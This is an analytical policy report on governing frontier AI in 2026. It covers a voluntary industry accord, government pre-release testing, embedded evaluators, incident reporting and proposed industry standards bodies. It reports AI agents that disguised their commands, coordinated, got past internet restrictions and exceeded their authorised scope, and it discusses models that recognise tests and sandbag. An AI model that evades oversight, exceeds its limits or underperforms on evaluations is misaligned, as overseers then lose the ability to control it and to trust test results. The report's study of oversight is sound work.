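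The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify. Safety findings therefore reach people whose job is to supervise management, which is useful when managers are under pressure to release a model quickly.

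The accord set no deadlines or penalties and named no agency to supervise compliance. The former CFIUS official objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, wording that a government lawyer would strike from a binding agreement because nobody can prove a breach of it. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the text later describes the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But a breach would still be hard to prove, because nobody has defined the "robust" controls that the companies committed to.

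### Who could stop a release

Suppose that a week before a planned release, an external auditor finds that a model can bypass the controls meant to stop it from attacking outside systems. The auditor reports to the board committee. The accord does not allow the auditor to delay the release, or require the auditor to tell the government or the public. The internal team can press for a repair, but it works for the managers who want to release the model.

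The committee is therefore the only body in the accord that could plausibly stop the release. But National Law Review notes that the text does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Its duty to ensure that the company fixes a fault does not clearly require it to keep the model off the market until then. The committee's power depends on what the full board gives it, and directors who use that power may soon lose their seats at a company with a controlling shareholder. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

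The accord gives no public official the power to stop the release, though another law might. Of the three degrees of government control, it doesn't reach even inspection, because the auditor is private and need not share the findings with the government. The accord also doesn't require the audit to be finished before release, so the auditor might find the fault only after customers have the model.

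### What has happened under the accord

Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump presented the task force as following from the accord in his post announcing it, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role.

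Clayton's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and other groups. The announcement gave him no power over any model. He has no background in the technology industry, but he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how auditors and board committees work, and the accord borrows from both. He opposes a pause in development and argues in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) that the United States can deal with the risks better if it reaches the most advanced AI first.

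According to the same report, Trump thinks federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse AI. Law enforcement partly addresses cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but it doesn't help much with loss of control, where there may be no bad actor to arrest.

The accord acquired some deadlines on December 3, when administration officials met the signatories, with SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, attending in xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

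- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. However, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The promise about the board committee, the one body that might stop a release, is also the least firm. The White House's statement, as CNA reports it, did not mention any penalty for missing a date.

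### The record of earlier pledges

The accord resembles a set of promises that the Biden administration obtained in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien considered the promises notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the promises, applied them to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. The first promise was to red-team these models, meaning that people inside and outside the company would try to misuse or break them in areas including biology and cybersecurity.

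PBS reported at the time that the 2023 commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord does not specify this either, and the former CFIUS official considers it less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop the test that others would use to grade them. This criticism applies equally to the standards meetings planned under the accord.

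A stronger pledge followed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, hosted by South Korea and Britain. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM open-weight models. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had therefore already stated more clearly than the accord does what they would do about a dangerous fault. But each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed them.

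Companies can easily withdraw voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception is large because it applies in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic had published the old policy, so everyone could see the change, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

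### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped important work later that year. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and spent several weeks without its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

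In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

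Two leading developers gave up training time in a competitive market without a court or regulator ordering them to, which is evidence in favour of voluntary restraint. The shelved release is the best example, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. Anthropic's pause also shows that a company may stop without a written pledge, though companies may also abandon the pledges they make.

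This evidence is limited, however. Most of the pauses followed incidents that had already reached other people's systems, when both companies were under intense public scrutiny. The companies also gave up fairly little compared with what a serious danger might require. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra when it shelved the successor, and the August pauses lasted weeks. Nobody knows whether either company would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

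OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after classifying it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber danger, but limited access to its full cyber capabilities. The decision may have been reasonable, but no outside body had to agree to it. Companies rarely announce the pauses they decided against, so the public record cannot show how often a company found a similar fault and carried on.

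### Speed and flexibility without an enforcer

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point first to their speed. The accord came together within weeks of the summer's incidents, and if the companies keep to the December timetable, every signatory will have an external auditor about three months after signing. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed a law broadly regulating AI. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage. Because the danger is growing every few months, a weak measure now may be worth more than a strong one in two years. Critics reply that only the promise came quickly. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation a recipe for disaster, and the former CFIUS official adds that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing the limits of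 their models.

The second defence is flexibility. National Law Review argues that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which could soon be obsolete. For similar reasons, Londono, writing for Cato, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves open important questions, including what the government's role should be. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, sees the same flexibility as the main fault. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

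These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a government can leave technical methods open and still decide who may act as an auditor, who sees the report and what happens after a bad result. The need for flexibility is a good reason not to write detailed tests into law, but a weak reason to let companies decide those other questions.

Defenders also see the accord as a first step towards law. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and both Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied with it as it stood, and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Earlier pledges have a mixed record of leading to law. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues, but more than three years later Congress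 has not passed such regulation. California has made safety frameworks mandatory, and they are much like those promised in Seoul, although the similarity doesn't prove that the pledge led to the law.

The November elections may have improved the chances of a federal statute. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono describes an appetite among the new members for heavy-handed regulation, which would have to survive a presidential veto, and he sees this as an opening for a light-touch law. The accord's four layers are an obvious candidate, since Trump would find it awkward to veto measures he had signed. But if Congress only copied them into a statute, companies would have a legal duty to hire an auditor but still no clear duty to hold back a model that failed the audit.

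## Government testing, resident examiners and shared threat information

A government can learn a lot about a model without the power to stop its release. Officials can test the model before release or rely on examiners who work inside the developer. They can also trade warnings with developers about who is misusing AI and how. The developer still decides what to do about the findings, so the value of these arrangements depends on how good the information is and whether the developer acts on it.

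### How a pre-release test works

No federal law requires developers to hand over their models, so government testing begins with an access agreement. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified environments, where testers can use intelligence that most company staff are not allowed to see.

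The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what it could do for someone who had stolen the weights or found a way around the refusals. Testing the model with its safeguards in place measures how well they hold. Capability and protection are separate, since a very capable model may be well guarded and a weak one may be harmless with hardly any protection.

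Next, the testers set the model tasks, such as UK AISI's simulated network attacks. CAISI can bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. When testing agents, testers have to examine how the model reached its result. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Reading every step helps but isn't foolproof, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach disguised the commands they ran.

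Testers report their findings to the developer, which can strengthen a safeguard, limit access, postpone the release or do nothing. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In its announcement, CAISI referred to "driving voluntary product improvements" but did not state how often a finding had changed a company's plans, so it is hard to judge how much the tests have achieved.

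### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the security agencies a much larger part in this work. The order tells officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

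Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it before the public. The developer and officials choose these partners together. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

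The framework has two large gaps. A model qualifies on its cyber skills alone, so one that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The access period is also tied to a planned release, so the order gives a developer no occasion to submit a purely internal research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

Outsiders know little about how the framework works in practice. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework but did not release the document or disclose the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the document as of September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies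 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published test can show attackers which methods work, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. But neither risk justifies the government withholding the names of the participants or the rules for handling a bad result.

#### CAISI's loss of independence

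CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop while the government implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The White House had already had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some officials resented the order because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment.

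The unit has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival, and his successor left after a few months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research, according to AP.

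Critics quoted by AP fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. UK AISI also kept publishing through the autumn, including results that reflected badly on its own control of the agents it was testing. A developer that ignores a warning may at least have to explain itself if the tester can publish, but a tester that reports only to the developer and the White House depends on one of them to act.

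### OpenAI's blueprint and Meta's alternative

OpenAI proposes strengthening CAISI in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), dated June 2, the same day as the executive order. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it proper funding, freedom to pay competitive salaries and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

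Under this plan, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also examine companies periodically. Their reviews would cover, among other things, powerful models in internal use and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development.

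Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, that because of the deadline, the test is binding only to the extent that CAISI can keep up. An agency with a tenth of the staff it needs would miss many deadlines, and the models would go on sale untested. A deadline is still reasonable in principle, because without one, a slow agency could block a release by never finishing its work. A rule that extended the deadline when early results were alarming would deal with both problems.

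Khan also worries about the order in which Congress would act. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress can override California's rules in a day, but building a capable CAISI and agreeing on how to measure loss of control would take years. If Congress overrode the state laws first, companies would have fewer enforceable duties in the meantime than they have now. OpenAI does ask for a complete federal framework before state laws are replaced, so the main danger is that Congress overrides those laws without first building the framework.

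Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects review before release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises his alternative, in which companies would give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. He argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". The executive order's access period is also a month, but a company could run its own final checks during that period and lose little time.

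Meta's proposal has an advantage over OpenAI's because officials would see a model while the developer could still easily change its training, and security agencies would have longer to prepare for it. Borrowing staff would also help a government that struggles to hire experts.

However, a partly trained model can be very different from the finished one. During one of OpenAI's training runs, for example, the model probed beyond its permitted limits more often as training went on, so an early copy would have looked better behaved than a later one. An early copy also lacks many of the safeguards that customers will encounter, so nobody can test them. The people best able to explain the model would also be employees of the company under examination. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta's plan does not mention external audits and has little on public reporting, so the company might never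 have to answer for a bad result.

The government could combine the two approaches by examining a model during training and again before release. Meta would presumably object that the second examination would cause delay, but that objection does not show that the first makes the second unnecessary.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times to see whether it will attack a system outside its task, and it never does. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. At this confidence level, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs.

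Lower failure rates remain quite possible. An agent that failed 0.5% of the time would still have about a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test that ended at Hugging Face. Among 20,000 agents, a 0.5% failure rate would mean about 100 failures.

Better assurance is expensive. The tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000. UK AISI estimates that a full run of its network simulation with a Claude model costs $85. At that price, the runs would cost about $2.6 million, roughly a quarter of CAISI's annual budget, to test one model for one kind of failure.

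The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they were not in July because the agents coordinated. Testers who tested one agent three hundred separate times would learn little about how a thousand agents would behave once they could communicate.

#### Models that recognise tests

Test runs must also be representative of real use, and they aren't if the model can detect that it is being tested. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites 2024 research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise. A model might therefore hide a dangerous skill, or behave well only while it expects to be checked.

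Suppose the model recognises 270 of the 300 runs as tests and behaves well in all of them, whatever it would do elsewhere. Only the other 30 runs provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every run, the clean result provides no evidence about real use. The tester usually doesn't know how many runs the model recognised, so there is no simple way to correct for this.

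This problem affects reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in a test, it has the skill. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have held back, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or too little computing time. A government should therefore be quicker to act on an alarming result than to relax after a reassuring one.

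#### Models in use before the test

Even a perfect test before release can come too late to prevent harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final pre-release version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A badly behaved model inside a company might also run unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt the training of its successor before any outside tester sees it. Mehta adds that companies often first use their most capable models internally, where few rules apply.

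Apollo's business is testing models, and it has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it gains if companies accept this argument. The July timeline still supports the argument, as well as Apollo's point that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its model. No test of the model alone would have predicted that OpenAI's staff would let a run continue after the June alert.

### Examiners inside the company

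An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea for frontier AI companies in a September 2026 essay and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised independent evaluation under the White House accord, but the accord does not require them to give evaluators similar access.

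Anthropic was the first company to begin giving this access, to METR, the non-profit that investigated the July breach. It announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

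METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the request was justified. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in the summer.

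Evaluators at Anthropic fall into three tiers, and those in higher tiers have more freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic says that an evaluator should be independent and hold no equity in the company it evaluates. Yet it pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture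 may do excellent work, but it has more to lose than METR if Anthropic dislikes its report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that it was voluntary, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention the promise. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller access Altman promised.

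#### Banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. In both industries, the examiners learn how an organisation behaves when nobody has prepared for a visit.

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for public authorities that have a legal right to be on site and can order changes, whereas METR entered at Anthropic's invitation. AP points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or dispense with their work. The comparison with banks therefore fairly describes what METR can see but greatly overstates its power to make Anthropic act.

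Another weakness is the small number of examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's earlier work at OpenAI partly supports this, because the investigators there had to leave most of the reading to an AI model. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, and suggests treating it as a pilot that should grow as the models become more capable.

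Mehta takes a further lesson from banking. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began watching for risks that built up across many banks, as well as checking each bank's own safety. AI companies have a similar problem when a method of bypassing one model's safeguards also works on other companies' models. Mehta wants a public coordinator to collect standard measurements from every developer, and proposes several formulas for them.

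One formula counts the hours experts have spent trying to break a model, multiplying each tester's hours by a score for independence and another for access, then adding the results. In Mehta's illustrative figures, full access to the weights scores 1.0 and access through the ordinary customer interface scores 0.2. A thousand hours of testing through the customer interface would therefore count for no more than 200 hours with full access. Mehta acknowledges that these scores are placeholders, but they show why a company's claim of "thousands of hours" of external testing means little by itself.

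Another formula estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

*Risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A powerful model with no outside connections would score close to zero. The July agents were also meant to have no outside connections, so a score based on OpenAI's intentions would have been badly wrong. Mehta partly accounts for this by setting a minimum reach score for any very capable model. A supervisor would still need someone on site to check whether a model was really isolated, which is one practical reason to combine these scores with resident examiners.

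### Sharing warnings with defenders

Test results are most valuable if they reach people who can use them before an attacker has a similar model. Anthropic acted on this in spring 2026, after it judged the cyber skills of its Mythos model too dangerous for an ordinary release. It created Project Glasswing, which gave selected cyber defenders controlled access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software while few others had a comparable tool.

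Limiting a model to a small group keeps it from more attackers but also excludes most defenders. OpenAI argued for wider access in its April 2026 cyber plan. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks users' credentials and gives approved users models that refuse fewer security requests, with varying levels of access. The company planned to extend the programme to federal, state and local governments and to smaller operators of critical infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security firms could build its cyber models into the products they sell. The company also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

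Each extra user makes it more likely that an attacker gets in with a stolen account or a false identity. But a rural hospital can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. OpenAI's wider approach is probably right for ordinary security work, provided it can quickly cut off users who turn out to be hostile. Glasswing's smaller group of users makes more sense for the most dangerous skills, where one bad user could do great harm.

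Finding software flaws faster creates more work for the people who repair them. The executive order therefore gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate participants' software scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to repair first.

#### A channel for secret information

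Governments also have information that developers need. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to make biological weapons and where they get stuck, while a developer sees only suspicious conversations.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to connect government agencies and AI companies. It would be a permanent body with secure computers and security-cleared staff from both. Agencies would share intelligence about attackers, and companies would report signs of misuse in a form that protects their users. Together they could design tests based on real plots and decide which biological information is too dangerous to circulate.

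Hersman wants the centre to give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Cyberattacks are common and organisations for sharing warnings about them already exist, whereas biological attacks are rare, AI companies have no equivalent channel, and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. Hersman was writing after the government had forced Anthropic to take two models down in June. She thinks both sides improvised the rules in that dispute because they had no shared facts.

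Her diagnosis is convincing, but such a centre would be difficult to run. Khan warns that declassifying and distributing intelligence may be much harder than collecting it. Companies would also pass information about their customers' conversations to intelligence agencies. Hersman calls for strong protection of civil liberties, which would require clear limits on what companies may send and how long the government may keep it, so that a student who asks an awkward question about viruses does not end up on a permanent list.

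### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

A warning about a possible attack may be too vague to act on, whereas an incident report describes something that has already happened. Mehta proposes that company staff, outside researchers and government testers send incident reports to a public coordinator. The coordinator would judge each report's severity and pass it, with a plan agreed in advance, to a group of defenders responsible for that kind of threat. Under this system, someone outside OpenAI could have questioned its response to the June alert.

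There is no federal system for collecting reports of AI incidents. Mehta found that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had a legal mandate to collect them. The president's task force has since told developers to report incidents, but an instruction is weaker than a statutory duty. OpenAI's blueprint would make reporting compulsory for "critical safety incidents involving deployed models". The word "deployed" could exclude a research model that escaped from an internal test.

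Unsettled definitions can delay a law even after it passes. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

The breach of an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a useful test of these rules. OpenAI learned of the breach in August 2026 and reported it to the government on September 10, a delay of between 10 and 40 days. A company needs some time to confirm what happened, since a hasty report may send investigators after the wrong cause. But it can send a short notice first and add the details later, because people whose health records may be at risk gain nothing from waiting for a complete account.

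California's law might not have helped. It gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and OpenAI would have missed that deadline if it learned of the breach before August 26. However, much of the law's definition of such an incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk, and a breach of personal records may involve none of these. Any report the law did require would have gone to officials in California, not to those who run Australia's health system.

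The same problem affects the American clearinghouse and Hersman's fusion centre. Either could have received a warning from OpenAI, but someone would still have had to decide to pass it to Australia. OpenAI's blueprint calls for trusted channels among democracies, and Mehta suggests a common reporting form that national authorities would recognise. Both would help with incidents that affect several countries. For a breach with one known victim, a simpler rule would probably work better. It would require the developer to notify the operator of the affected system directly within a few days, whatever the country.

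## Industry bodies and private auditors supervised by government

Embedded evaluators such as METR can work only where a developer gives them access. A government could make outside checks less dependent on the developer, without doing all the checking itself, by supervising an industry-funded body or licensing private auditors.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. A licensed private auditor is a firm or non-profit authorised by the state to check companies against a standard. It sells a service and has no members. Under either arrangement, a company that breaks the rules can lose something valuable, such as its membership or certificate, whereas one that breaks a voluntary pledge mostly risks embarrassment.

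A state regulator, by contrast, enforces the rules with its own officials. Australia announced plans for one on November 10, 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on those that did not. The government has not yet published a draft law.

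### How FINRA works

AI companies often cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. Member fees fund FINRA, and its staff set qualifying exams for brokers, inspect firms' records and investigate suspected misconduct. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. An expelled firm usually closes because it can no longer deal with the public.

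The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which can reject them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can take action against brokerage firms directly.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body that could bar an AI developer from the market would probably face the same legal challenge, so its government supervisor would need enough expertise to review a dispute about a frontier model quickly.

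FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. An AI body would find this advantage hard to copy because it might have fewer than ten members, each paying a large share of its costs and employing many of the people it would like to hire.

### Two proposed bodies for frontier AI

Google proposed an AI counterpart to FINRA in June 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, though Pielemeier and colleagues call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a similar body to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on his idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*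 (2026).

The plan soon changed. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| | FINRA | FARO, as Google proposed it | Standards Authority, as reported |
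|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC | A federal agency, such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department | None |
| Funding | Mainly fees from members | Industry | Not reported; Hassabis's July proposal relied mostly on industry money |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that deal with the public | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Undecided |
| Certification | Brokers must pass exams and register | Developers vouch for their own models before release; outside auditors check procedures yearly | The body would certify auditors and might test models itself |
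| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not specified | Not specified |

FARO would initially define a frontier model by California's computing threshold. Google wants to replace this threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model would not meet the new definition just because it tended to escape its operators' control, which is an odd omission given the events of July.

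Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own safety framework and tested the model properly. Auditors would later check whether the company had followed its procedures, but would examine the models themselves only once FARO had adopted technical standards. Google describes bodies like FINRA as enforcing binding rules, but it does not explain what FARO could do to a company that made a false attestation. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as voluntary. If a company could decline an audit, FARO would be much weaker than bodies like FINRA.

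The fullest account of the Standards Authority's duties is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. Its planners disagreed about whether it should also test models, since CAISI already does so. They did not expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, although its standards could apply to these companies later if their models became capable enough. These evaluations would therefore miss the open-weight models that Stephen Casper's group considered a likely source of an AI-enabled terrorist attack.

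#### Why the government dropped out

According to 李, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

Losing the government supervisor also makes the plan more vulnerable to challenge under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Antitrust officials think companies can already cooperate on safety without a special exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that approved of companies sharing technical details of cyber threats.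 That statement would probably cover a shared warning about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. It would not clearly cover an agreement about who may release a model and when, the kind of decision a strong standards body would have to make.

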